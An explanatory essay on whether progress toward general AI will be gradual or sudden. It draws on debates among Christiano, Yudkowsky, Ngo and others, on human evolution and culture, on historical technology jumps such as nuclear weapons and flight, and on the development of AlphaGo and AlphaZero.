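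Christiano adds that the traits selection favours can change quickly as a species and its surroundings change, and that selection does not favour traits for their benefit to distant descendants. Selection also acts mostly on individuals, and someone who teaches a useful skill to the next generation may gain little even though the group gains a lot. In his view, traits change smoothly while evolution is selecting for them, but other traits can change abruptly. AI developers always select for usefulness, so it should rise smoothly.

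If he is right, an AI at the level of a chimpanzee would, unlike a real chimpanzee, be shaped entirely for useful work, and people would pay for it despite its limits. Christiano said in an interview that an intelligence no smarter than a crow, but designed for science and engineering, could conceivably outdo people at both. AI Impacts adds that it is unclear whether humans are disproportionately better than earlier hominids, the family of great apes and human ancestors, at the things selection did reward, such as surviving and getting on in a group.

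Yudkowsky replied that the same holds for humans. Their ancestors were selected for chipping handaxes, carrying water and outwitting one another, not for nuclear engineering, but the abilities they gained also made nuclear engineering possible. In his view, chimpanzees are useless for such work because they lack generality, and a power station requires so many unfamiliar skills that no animal could have evolved each one separately. He accused Christiano of arguing from ignorance by showing that AI development differs from evolution and then assuming that the difference makes progress smooth.

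This is a fair complaint about the last step of Christiano's argument, because a different process could produce a different curve that still isn't smooth. But Yudkowsky also conceded that deliberate work towards generality should change the curve somewhat, and he found it very plausible that the first general AI would have a less sophisticated mind than a chimpanzee's. He doubted it would stay weak for long, since its developers could follow an exciting result by giving the system a hundred times more computing power. He also thought it might start with skills no early human had, such as writing code. The two therefore disagree mainly about how many finished systems would come between a weak general AI and a powerful one.

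Rob Bensinger has said that people at MIRI agree with Christiano that evolution selected only weakly for general intelligence, and he gives this as one reason he avoids the phrase "human-level AI". If neither people nor crows are well adapted to science, engineers may be able to build systems that beat both sooner than a comparison with brains would suggest. Bensinger thinks this premise doesn't settle whether AI will advance through a few discoveries that suddenly make much better use of existing computers or through many small improvements. Only the first would favour a jump, and the history of apes provides little evidence about which is more likely.

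Christiano's argument assumes that developers will keep making every simple change that would greatly improve their systems. Ngo put the chance of this at about 30%. Scientists have overlooked large opportunities before, as when AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after a critical book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. Ngo also doubted that anyone who had never seen culture would have predicted what it could do for an ape. Developers leave most of the design of a modern AI to an automatic training process and may train it on whatever tasks are easiest to score, so they could miss an important ability much as natural selection did.

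One commenter on Ngo's essay replied that the goal of optimization matters more than the skill of the optimizer. Even clumsy developers would notice an improvement in usefulness because they measure it, whereas natural selection did not reward a talent for chemistry. This seems right for abilities that become useful gradually. It is less reassuring about an ability that is useless until several parts are in place, because measuring usefulness would not lead developers to it.

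### Learning from other people

Some researchers, including the anthropologist Joseph Henrich in *The Secret of Our Success*, think the decisive change was in how people learn from one another. Henrich argues that people succeed because each generation inherits tools, recipes and techniques that no individual could have invented alone. This process was hard to start, because a large brain for learning is worth having only where there is a lot to learn, and know-how accumulates only among animals that are good at learning. He suggests that living on the ground helped our ancestors overcome this problem by freeing their hands for tools and making it easier to find tools that others had left and to watch how others used them.

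Ngo turned this into an argument about AI in 2021. Human and chimpanzee brains are very similar and diverged recently, so he doubts that the way they think changed fundamentally. He lists three differences instead: people have larger brains, a range of small adaptations that help them learn from others, such as infants' attention to speech, and an upbringing surrounded by culture. He expects that chimpanzees with the same adaptations and upbringing could hold down a range of manual jobs. He considers Washoe, a chimpanzee who grew up in a human family, a moderately impressive but very uncertain precedent.

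Small adaptations could matter so much because culture is very sensitive to copying errors. Suppose each person who learns a skill tries to pass it on to one other person, and each attempt succeeds with probability $p$. The expected number of people who ever have the skill, including its inventor, is $1/(1-p)$, the same sum as for ideas that lead to further ideas. On average, a skill reaches 10 people before it dies out at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95%, and 100 at 99%. If a species became slightly better at imitation each millennium, its culture would accumulate little for a very long time, and then a great deal.

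This would explain how human achievement could rise steeply without a steep rise in individual intelligence. It also fits the timing. People had brains as large as today's for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone farmed or wrote, and nearly everything in Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees, including power stations and the Moon landings, came long afterwards.

Christiano's argument doesn't explain why other animals failed to develop much culture. In his essay, Ngo gave a 40% probability that culture is of little use to an animal until its other abilities are nearly human, 45% that it would be useful earlier but selection rarely favors it directly, and 15% that it is too complicated for such an animal to acquire. Only the second explanation supports Christiano. If culture becomes useful or learnable only above some level of ability, the sharp change comes from how abilities combine,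 and an AI developer might see a similar change.

### Apes and two-year-olds on the same tests

If culture explains most of the difference between humans and apes, a person who has absorbed little of it yet should reason about ordinary objects roughly as well as an ape does. Herrmann and colleagues tested this in 2007 by giving the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year and were still years away from school. The chimpanzees lived in African sanctuaries and were aged 3 to 21, with an average age of 10.

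Each participant worked through the tasks alone with a human experimenter, over several days. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as following a reward as cups changed places or choosing the larger of two amounts. Others concerned other minds, such as following someone's gaze or copying a demonstrated solution. The average share of correct responses was as follows:

| Tests | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
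|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical world** | **68%** | **68%** | **59%** |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causes and tools | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **Social world** | **74%** | **36%** | **33%** |
| Learning by watching | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' aims and attention | 65% | 40% | 36% |

Herrmann and colleagues think that children have a special talent for social learning, which lets them pick up the rest of what people know. They concluded that humans do not simply have more general intelligence than apes, because the children would then have led in both domains.

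The averages combine tasks with different results. In the one task that required using a tool, 74% of chimpanzees succeeded, compared with 23% of children. The children did better on the three tasks that required judging a cause before acting. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that the results could instead mean people are distinctive in understanding hidden causes of every kind, including other people's thoughts. That would be closer to the general ability that proponents of the jump view have in mind.

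Learning by watching makes up a third of the social score, though it was measured with only three trials per participant. Without it, the children's social average would be about 69% and the chimpanzees' about 49%. The gap would shrink by nearly half, from 38 points to 20, but would still be large.

Upbringing may also have widened the gap. The children had spent their whole lives with people, and a parent sat with them during the tests. Ngo thinks such comparisons are heavily biased towards humans unless the apes grew up in a similar way. Herrmann and colleagues reply that their apes had grown up in close contact with people and were bolder than the children with unfamiliar objects and people.

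Age is a bigger problem for using the result as evidence against a jump. A two-year-old's brain is still developing, while many of the chimpanzees were adolescents or adults. Equal scores show that children do not start with a large lead in physical reasoning, but they do not show how far children would later pull ahead without culture. Nobody can test that, because it would mean raising children without language or company. AI Impacts asked whether individual humans are radically better than apes at particular mental abilities. The answer is no for small children solving simple physical problems, but the question remains open for adults.

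### Whether AI has a similar bottleneck

If culture does explain most of the change, Ngo argues, such a change can happen only once, and for AI it has already happened. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing from the start, so no later system will gain much by being the first to learn from it. He also thinks culture was a sharp threshold for humans only because no other intelligent species was there to teach them, and that with a teacher they would have developed more gradually.

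Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, took this further. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, compares how much learning takes place in a brain with how much takes place in the genes. (The "sharp left turn" is a sudden surge in an AI's abilities that leaves safety methods behind.) If a brain updates itself twice a second for a generation of 20 years, it makes

$$2 \times 20 \times (3.15 \times 10^7) \approx 1.26 \text{ billion}$$

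updates, where the last factor is the number of seconds in a year. Evolution makes one update in that time. Before culture, nearly everything an animal learned died with it. If culture preserved even a ten-thousandth of what people learned, it would still advance about 100,000 times faster than the genes.

The exact figure means little, since a change in one brain and a change in a species' gene pool are hardly the same unit. But the argument needs only a very large difference, and there surely was one. Once people could pass on what they learned, an enormous amount of learning that would have been lost began to accumulate. Pope thinks AI development has no comparable waste. Developers spend most of their computing power on training one large model, so they could not get a billionfold gain by eliminating waste. He still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, through AI that improves AI or gathers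 its own training data, but he expects neither to bring as large a leap as culture did.

Critics objected to his claim that once people understand what happened to humans, they should stop using evolution as evidence about AI. Understanding one cause doesn't show that it was the only one, and a standard this strict would rule out nearly every historical comparison. Critics also pointed out that chimpanzees already learn some behaviour from one another, so culture did not begin with humans. Something made human culture accumulate where chimpanzee culture had not, and a change in individual minds may have been part of the cause.

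Present-day AI suggests a further reply. Pope's bottleneck was that individuals learned a great deal and then lost it, and AI models still do something similar when people use them, as GPT-6 Astra does at the end of each session. Across millions of sessions a day, the lost learning could be substantial. If a new method let models keep it and share it with every copy, the change might resemble the arrival of culture more closely than Pope allowed. But a session in which a model reads one company's files may teach it little of general use, and developers can already train new models on records of what earlier ones did. Pope is probably right that the gain would be far smaller than a billionfold, but a much smaller gain could still be a jump.

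Shulman suggested another possible threshold in long chains of reasoning, where accuracy matters for much the same reason as it does in copying a skill. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a hundred-step task without error about 37% of the time, and one that is right 99.9% of the time does so about 90% of the time. AI that made fewer mistakes per step could therefore improve very quickly at programming or management. Success rises steeply with accuracy, but there would be some warning, since a system at 99.5% would already succeed about 61% of the time.

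Yudkowsky draws a broader lesson from culture than Ngo does. In a 2021 discussion with Ngo, he agreed that culture or communication may have been a threshold in human history. But he thought it was a mistake to treat that threshold as peculiar to humans and then expect AI's history to be simple, because in his view complicated systems often have thresholds. His argument is a reason to be less sure of the gradual view, though it leaves open where a threshold would lie and how large its effect would be.

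Christiano replied to this kind of argument that he expects a faster process to overtake a slower one when the two are equally fast. Culture, for instance, would have overtaken genetic evolution when it was changing people's lives about as quickly as their genes were, and only later become thousands of times faster. Observers at the time would have seen it coming. Yudkowsky answered by asking when in prehistory the two had been equally fast. Nobody knows, but that doesn't show there was no such moment.

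### How far one case can move an opinion

Human evolution proves that general intelligence is possible, and that a large primate brain with some modifications is enough for it. It cannot show which modification mattered. Larger brains, language, teaching and tool use all developed in the same line of apes, each probably encouraged the others, and no other species has made the same transition without one of them. There is also a selection effect, because only a species that had made the transition could ask how it happened, and it would find that its own ancestors had succeeded, however unlikely that was.

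Ngo described an experiment in which breeders would select, in each generation, the monkeys that seemed to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation. If Christiano is right, the monkeys should improve much more steadily than human ancestors did, because the breeders would be selecting for the right thing from the start. Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking that the monkeys' progress would be about as abrupt as that of human ancestors. The experiment would take far too long to run, so both are guessing.

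Christiano proposed a limit on how much the human case should change anyone's mind. Suppose that, before looking at apes at all, someone gives probability $q$ to his explanation, on which progress in intelligence is smooth when selection favours it and natural selection mostly favoured other things. That explanation would produce a gap between humans and chimpanzees even in a world where AI progress will be smooth. The gap therefore has a probability of at least $q$ in the smooth world and at most 1 in a world of jumps, so that

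$$\frac{P(\text{gap} \mid \text{jumps})}{P(\text{gap} \mid \text{smooth})} \le \frac{1}{q}.$$

Someone who initially gave a jump a 20% chance and set $q$ at one half could at most double the odds, from 1 to 4 to 1 to 2, which is a probability of 33%. With $q$ at one tenth, the probability could rise as high as 71%.

Yudkowsky distrusts this reasoning because he thinks explanations that excuse an awkward fact usually deserve a low prior probability. But he and his colleagues accept half of this explanation, that natural selection was not selecting for science. The two sides disagree about the other half, that steady selection for usefulness would have produced steady progress, and the apes offer no independent test of it. People who already expect complex abilities to build up smoothly will set $q$ high and learn little from human evolution, while those who expect thresholds will set it low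 and see the same facts as strong support for their existing view.

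## Nuclear weapons, aircraft and the record of past inventions

Human evolution is a single case, and nobody was trying to bring it about. The history of technology has many cases in which people were trying hard to improve something, as AI developers are now. A jump to AGI would need little special explanation if large jumps are common in that history, but if they are rare, anyone who predicts one needs a reason to think that AGI is unusual.

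### How often technologies have jumped

Between 2015 and 2019, AI Impacts asked the public for examples of jumps. According to Discover, it offered $50 to $500 for a strong one. The group collected around ninety suggestions, then looked for historical data on things each invention might have changed, such as the height of the tallest building or the amount of cotton one worker could clean in a day. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 such trends. In 20 of them, at least one advance was worth ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. In 15, at least one was worth 100 years or more.

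Many of these jumps mean little, because the earlier record is so patchy that almost any new point would fall off the trend line. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) therefore used her own judgement to separate clear breaks from doubtful ones. Of the 63 events that caused a jump, she judged that ten clearly brought more than 100 years of progress, five clearly brought between 10 and 100, and the other 48 were doubtful. The ten that brought more than 100 years are the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, a German long-range gun of the First World War, the first intercontinental missile, nuclear weapons and a ceramic superconductor.

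Even in some of the clear cases, the size of the jump depends on which curve is used to project the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the largest warships had been growing along an even steeper curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. The ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

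In any given year, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of a clear jump of over 100 years' progress, or roughly 1% per decade. Yet such jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress in these trends. The second figure is the more relevant base rate for AGI, because the question is whether the progress will come all at once, assuming it happens.

Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts was looking for jumps when it chose its trends. It found a clear jump of over 100 years in 32% of them. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate estimate by Nuño Sempere, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Sempere assumed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves 4 in 50, or 8%.

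Measuring jumps in years of past progress also makes long jumps easier in slow fields. Chemical explosives became about four times as powerful, weight for weight, over roughly a thousand years. At that rate, an explosive just 15% better than the last would be a 100-year jump. In a field that doubles its performance every year, a 100-year jump would be a $2^{100}$-fold improvement, which nobody expects in any field. The rarity of 100-year jumps is therefore weak evidence about whether AI could make a five-year or ten-year jump, which might be enormous.

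The most useful result for AI in the AI Impacts survey may be that features of a product, such as the size of a ship, jumped much more often than measures closer to the product's purpose, such as how much cotton a machine cleans in a day. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting doubtful ones, and two of those were over 100 years. The six measures of product performance had two jumps in total, both under 100 years. The gradual view predicts this difference, since people work hardest on what a product is for, but six trends is a small sample.

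Jumps also tended to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. After the ceramic superconductor of 1987, for example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.41 before. This pattern resembles Soares's picture of new systems on steeper curves, although Grace called the link between jumps and rate changes a quick observation that needed checking.

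### Nuclear weapons

A nuclear explosion is a chain reaction. A neutron splits a heavy atom, which releases energy and more neutrons, and these may split further atoms. In a small lump of uranium, most of the neutrons escape through the surface. If each split causes 0.9 further splits on average, the chain totals only ten splits, including the first, by the same calculation as for ideas that lead to further ideas. If each causes two, the number doubles at every step, and about 80 doublings would split a kilogram of uranium. The critical mass is the amount of material at which the reaction can just sustain itself.

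Before 1945, the best explosives had gone from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power in roughly a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power. At the old rate, that improvement would have taken

$$1000 \times \frac{\ln(4500/2)}{\ln 4} \approx 5{,}600 \text{ years}.$$

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more detailed data and estimates the jump at about 7,000 years. Other ways of estimating the earlier trend still give more than 3,000 years.

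AI Impacts attributes the jump mainly to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, rather than to the threshold. Splitting a kilogram of uranium releases about 17 million times as much energy as exploding a kilogram of TNT, and no fuel comes near the middle of that range. Per kilogram, the first bombs released only about one four-thousandth of the energy of fully split uranium, but this was still thousands of times as much as TNT.

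Grace (2015) argued in *What's up with nuclear weapons?* that the critical mass also mattered because it ruled out weak first bombs. She contrasted this with jet-powered cars, which were only slightly faster than ordinary cars when they first beat them and then kept improving. A commenter objected that engineers can make very weak nuclear bombs, such as the American Davy Crockett, which had the force of just 10 tons of TNT. But that bomb was also small, so its power per kilogram was still much closer to that of other nuclear weapons.

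To repeat this pattern, AGI would need both a threshold and something like the energy gap, meaning a way of thinking so much more productive than existing methods that even an inefficient first version would beat them all.

The jump disappears if one measures explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts' estimates, roughly in 2014 dollars, are as follows:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
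|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Nuclear bombs to 1946, production only | $16,800 |
| Nuclear bombs to 1946, including development | $111,000 |
| Nuclear weapons the US planned in 2013 | $400 |

The figures for chemical explosives cover only the explosive itself, and AI Impacts found too few early prices to establish a trend. Still, the first nuclear bombs were clearly not a cheap source of explosive power, though they may have been cheap as weapons. *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (Grace, 2015) notes that one atomic bomb needs one plane, while the same force in small bombs needs a great many, and that planes and crews cost far more than bombs. The cost of destroying a city may therefore have fallen suddenly even though the cost of explosive power did not.

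### Aircraft and guns

Powered flight went from impossible to possible within a few years. The Wright brothers could learn from gliders and from pioneers such as Otto Lilienthal, but there were few useful intermediate stages between a machine that could not stay in the air and one that could. Few other people were working on the problem, so the two brothers, who had a wind tunnel, could solve the problems of wing shape, engine weight and control in quick succession.

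Early aeroplanes still flew only a few hundred feet, and the Wrights' machine had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano and Yudkowsky, Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, said that on Christiano's view the first flight was no jump, because it did not improve anything that large numbers of people were working on, such as the cost of travelling a mile. Lowering that cost took decades of investment. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point, which was that the machine flew when earlier ones had not, and that nobody could have predicted this by studying the travel industry.

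Aircraft caused a large jump in 1919, when the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was about four times as fast as the best liner. That put the speed of carrying a military load across the ocean 351 years ahead of its trend. Planes had been getting faster for years but had lacked the range to cross some 1,600 miles of water, so the first crossing reflected years of gains in speed all at once. Grace estimates that if the Wrights' first plane had been able to cross in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend.

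In 1957, the first intercontinental missile caused another such jump, of about 500 years. A missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can cross an ocean only if it is already travelling at thousands of miles an hour. Grace points out that anyone following the speed of rockets could have seen this jump coming. If an AI's output jumped because its weakest skill had become good enough, people who tracked each skill separately would likewise have had some warning.

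Guns developed much more gradually. The fifteenth-century arquebus did more damage than a crossbow and was easier to use, but it was slower and less accurate. Muskets and then rifles followed, and each was useful enough to pay for work on the next. When AI Impacts looked into a suggestion that breech-loading rifles, which load from the rear, had been a jump, it found that other guns could already fire about as fast.

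In 2022, AI Impacts observed that the first version of a new technology is almost always terrible. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first laser made a spot too dim to photograph for publication. The first transatlantic telegraph cable increased the speed of sending a short message by more than 2,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been quicker for anything over about 1,400 words, and the cable soon failed. AI Impacts called nuclear weapons the clearest exception. It thought physicists would probably have built a useless test device first without the pressures of war, secrecy and scarce material.

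AI resembles guns in that many people work on it and its weaker versions sell. Flight came as a jump because nobody else was trying, and that is unlikely to cause a jump in AI. A jump could still happen if some essential part of general intelligence is useless until it is complete.

### When crossing a line is worth a fortune

A boat that can almost reach the next island is far less useful than one that can reach it. According to the argument from payoff thresholds, AI may have a similar threshold, perhaps the point where it can replace a researcher or outcompete people generally.

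The economic reply, as with the imagined 500-metre-a-second gun, is that the cost of crossing the threshold would use up most of the gain. AI Impacts cited nuclear weapons as support. However, this explanation assumes that people consider a project for years and start it as soon as it is worth the price. Grace found that this did not happen with nuclear weapons, because nobody had considered the project earlier and rejected it as too expensive. Physicists mostly did not believe the weapons were feasible until around 1939, and within a few years the United States had spent about 1% of a year's national income on them.

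Grace suggested that spending after the discovery may have used up the gain instead. The United States paid to get the bomb sooner, for example by enriching uranium in several ways at once, and other countries' later projects were much cheaper. She called these guesses speculative. If they are right, the economic reply has little bearing on lines of research that nobody has seen. A new AI algorithm might also run on computers that developers already own, whereas uranium was expensive to enrich no matter how good the physics was. In that case, value for money could jump too, at least until rivals understood what had happened and bid up the price of chips.

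### Slightly worse versions and small innovations

Christiano's general case for gradual progress applies even if nobody knows where the line is. For most things people want to build, a slightly worse version is easier to work out and almost as valuable, so if many people are trying, somebody will get the worse version working first. Before there is an incredibly intelligent AI, there should be a slightly less intelligent one that is already transforming the world.

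In a later discussion with Ngo and colleagues, Christiano said the Wrights had so little competition because their first aeroplane needed a great deal of improvement before it was worth much. In his experience, making something valuable generally takes a lot of work, and bigger rewards attract more people to do it. He was therefore confident that small ideas would rarely have huge effects in AI, by then a large industry, and he expected progress to become less jumpy as the field grew.

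Yudkowsky accepts that an earlier version always exists but denies that it has to matter. In his debate with Christiano, he gave the example of the first self-sustaining nuclear reactor, at the University of Chicago. He said an almost critical reactor existed about an hour before it. He also asked where to find the company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value.

The reactor is a better example than Amazon, because a gap in market value doesn't show a gap in quality. A retailer can be nearly as good as Amazon and still lose most of its customers to it. The reactor shows that the weak point in Christiano's argument is the phrase "almost as valuable". That phrase fits a slightly worse gun but not a bomb with slightly too little uranium, which is worth nothing.

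Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, reaches a similar conclusion to Christiano's from research on innovation. In a 2018 Overcoming Bias post, *How deviant recent AI progress lumpiness*, he argued that most of the value of innovation comes from many small advances and only a little from rare big ones. His evidence included citation counts, which have nearly the same distribution in most fields once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. A field with unusually large breakthroughs should have unusually concentrated citations, and Hanson expected that recent machine learning did not.

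Hanson acknowledged that this could mislead if researchers cite papers according to their rank within their field, though he thought that unlikely. The best paper of the year would then get the same share of citations whether it was a great discovery or a minor one, and citations would look alike across fields even if the fields differed greatly.

A commenter raised a more basic problem. The first atomic bomb also depended on many small advances, but none of them produced any explosion until together they produced one of 22 kilotons. Small advances produce smooth progress only if each is useful when it arrives. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson pointed out that big insights usually need many small ones to make them work, which he thought smooths progress. That holds if the big insight comes first and the small ones gradually improve it, but a big insight that comes last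 may make all the others useful at once.

Hanson later added that sudden large advances, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that stay secret within one project are each quite rare. A sudden AGI under one developer's control might need all three, and if they were independent, the combination would be much rarer than any one of them. But they may not be independent, since a technology that improves nearly every ability could also speed up its own development.

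### Whether ships and bridges are relevant

Bensinger doubted in 2021 that any of this history had much to do with AGI. He imagined two universes, only one of which contains an undiscovered algorithm that can match human scientists without enormous computing power. Whether such an algorithm exists is a fact about computation, and he saw no reason why ships or bridges should have developed differently in the two universes. If they would have developed the same way in both, we can't use their history to work out which universe we are in.

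He gave the example of someone in 1800 who learns from an alien that new physics will make city-destroying bombs possible. He argued that this person should estimate the bombs' power by thinking about physics and ignore the history of boats. Yudkowsky agreed, and compared the gradualists to people who observe early humans and try to judge whether any species will leave the atmosphere by measuring how high various animals fly.

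Christiano and colleagues record several answers. Cotra said that AI Impacts' survey relies on only one similarity between bridges and AI, that people try hard to improve both. It measures how often, in such cases, someone finds an idea that brings a large improvement all at once. Carl Shulman argued from the history of technology, including computer science, that useful ideas are not concentrated in a few huge discoveries. He already expected AI to speed up AI research, and thought a massive leap from one secret algorithm at the same moment would be a "separate, additional miracle".

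Ngo found Bensinger's point about unrelated subjects fairly compelling, but thought we could also learn about people from history. If great leaps of insight are rare, researchers are more likely to reach AGI by a route that doesn't need one. And if people usually exaggerate the difference between new technologies and old ones, they may be doing so with AGI. Bensinger replied that neither fact would have helped anyone in 1800 estimate the power of a nuclear bomb.

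They were partly answering different questions. The power of a new algorithm depends on how it works, as Bensinger says. But history is relevant to how likely researchers are to need a new algorithm and find it in one step, because that depends partly on how research usually goes.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used history as a starting point that better evidence could replace. If about one technology in 20 has had a sudden large impact, he would start at 5% for AGI and adjust as he learned more. He compared this to judging a claim that a stranger named Alice keeps a fake skeleton at home. The claim is doubtful at first, but becomes more plausible if she runs a haunted house every Halloween.

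Suppose someone starts at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and thinks that what we know about intelligence is ten times as likely if AGI will be a jump as if it won't. Their odds become 10 to 19, or about 34%. Shah saw no evidence that strong. He thought much depended on whether general intelligence is a different kind of thing from what neural networks do, as nuclear energy differs from chemical energy, and he guessed that it isn't. Bensinger said that facts about computer science and human thought could persuade him that AGI would be mostly a bigger version of existing models, but that a hundred facts about steam engines and telescopes could not.

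## AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Bensinger wanted evidence from computer science rather than steam engines, and the board game Go provides some. Between 2015 and 2017, DeepMind's Go programs went from roughly the level of a strong amateur to far beyond any human player, a pace Yudkowsky noted in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017). He had long argued that AI would gain ability very fast once it could improve its own design, a process nicknamed "foom". The Go programs gained ability very fast without any self-improvement, because engineers had made their design better and simpler. Bensinger expects AI to pass human scientists in a similar way.

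Soares also draws on AlphaGo and AlphaZero for his picture of redesigned systems improving along steeper curves, though he conceded in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* that neither program's capabilities jumped during training.

### How the programs worked

A Go player chooses among about 250 legal moves each turn, and a game lasts about 150 moves, which allows roughly $250^{150} \approx 10^{360}$ sequences of play. No computer can check them all, so a program has to explore a small part of the tree of moves and replies and judge the positions it reaches. Chess programs judged positions with rules that experts had written and tuned by hand. Nobody had found good enough rules for Go, so the best Go programs played each position out to the end many times with quick, crude moves and counted the wins, a method called Monte Carlo tree search.

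*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described AlphaGo, which added two neural networks to this search. The policy network proposes moves. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from human games until it predicted the player's next move 57% of the time, against 44% for the best rival program. A copy then played against earlier versions of itself and learned to favour moves that led to wins. The value network estimates who will win from a given position. It learned from another 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play, because an earlier version trained on whole games had memorised the results. All this training took about a month on 50 graphics chips (GPUs).

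During a game, AlphaGo simulates many lines of play. At each step of a line, it takes the move with the highest value of

$$Q + c\,\frac{P}{1+N},$$

where $Q$ is the average result of earlier lines through that move, $P$ is the probability the policy network gives it, $N$ is how often the search has already tried it, and $c$ controls how much the search explores. The search therefore begins with moves that look promising and shifts towards moves that have worked. At the end of each line, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of one quick playout.

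In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, though it lost two of five faster informal games. In March 2016 a larger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1.

In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, presented the rebuilt system, AlphaGo Zero. It used no human games and no playouts, and a single network both proposed moves and judged positions. It started with random moves and learned from its own search. A search guided by the network usually finds better moves than the network alone, so training adjusts the network to agree with the search and to predict the winner. Apart from a small penalty on large parameters, training minimises

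$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a.$$

Here $z$ is the result of the game, $v$ is the network's prediction of that result, and $\pi_a$ and $p_a$ are the probabilities that the search and the network assign to move $a$. A better network makes the search stronger, and training then moves the network's probabilities toward those of the stronger search.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat that version 100–0. It used four of Google's specialised AI chips (TPUs), while the earlier version used 48.

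DeepMind then applied nearly the same algorithm to chess and shogi (Japanese chess), as well as Go. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2018) reported that this program, AlphaZero, overtook the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours of training and the leading shogi program, Elmo, after two. In Go it took 30 hours to pass the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. The fully trained program won 155 games against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew 839. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. The training times are short partly because 5,000 TPU chips played the practice games, and one chip would need more than two years to do what that many did in four hours.

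### How far ahead of the trend

Go and chess programs have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

In his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 rating points a year before AlphaGo. A 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. He put DeepMind's best system about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012, which is 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of trend. Some of the lead came from better hardware, and ratings based on self-play tend to exaggerate differences between the strongest programs. His final estimate was still about ten years ahead of trend, up from five or six at the start of the exchange.

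His starting date may be too early. The best program DeepMind tested against AlphaGo was the 2015 version of Crazy Stone, which is also about 3,200 points below AlphaGo Zero. Counting from 2015 gives a lead of about 14 years before adjusting for hardware or inflated ratings.

But DeepMind built several systems in that time, so the lead did not come in a single jump. The table shows the gains in published ratings as years of progress, at Christiano's rate of 200 points a year, minus the time between versions.

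| Program | Date | Chips used in play | Rating | Jump over the previous program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 2015 | 32 CPUs | 1,929 | – |
| AlphaGo, against Fan Hui | October 2015 | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | 3,144 | 6.1 years |
| AlphaGo, against Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 | 2.6 years |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 | 4.8 years |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days' training | October 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 | 0.9 years |

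No single step amounted to ten years of progress, the threshold AI Impacts uses for a large jump. If DeepMind had worked in private and shown only the last program, the same research would have looked like a single jump of 14 years.

Most of the gain from rebuilding the system came with AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online. Master had the new architecture and learning method but still started from human games. When Silver and colleagues tested the network changes separately, a more modern type of network added over 600 points, and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more. Together, these gains roughly equal Master's lead over its predecessor. Two fairly simple design changes therefore added about as much strength as five years of the field's earlier progress, which supports Soares's account of where big gains come from.

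Christiano's main reply was that very few people had been working on Go. AlphaGo took far more engineering than any earlier Go program, so its win was no great surprise. The hardware had changed too. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, the programs at one event in November 2014 ran on laptops with two processor cores.

Hardware alone would not have been enough. On a single machine with 48 CPUs, AlphaGo was rated only 1,457 with both networks switched off, well below Crazy Stone. Silver and colleagues measured its rating at 2,181 with the networks running on one GPU and 2,890 with eight. The extra chips helped because the new design could use them. The improvement was still large, even though greater effort explains why it was available in 2015. That explanation suggests, as the Wright brothers' case did, that such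 jumps are more likely in neglected fields.

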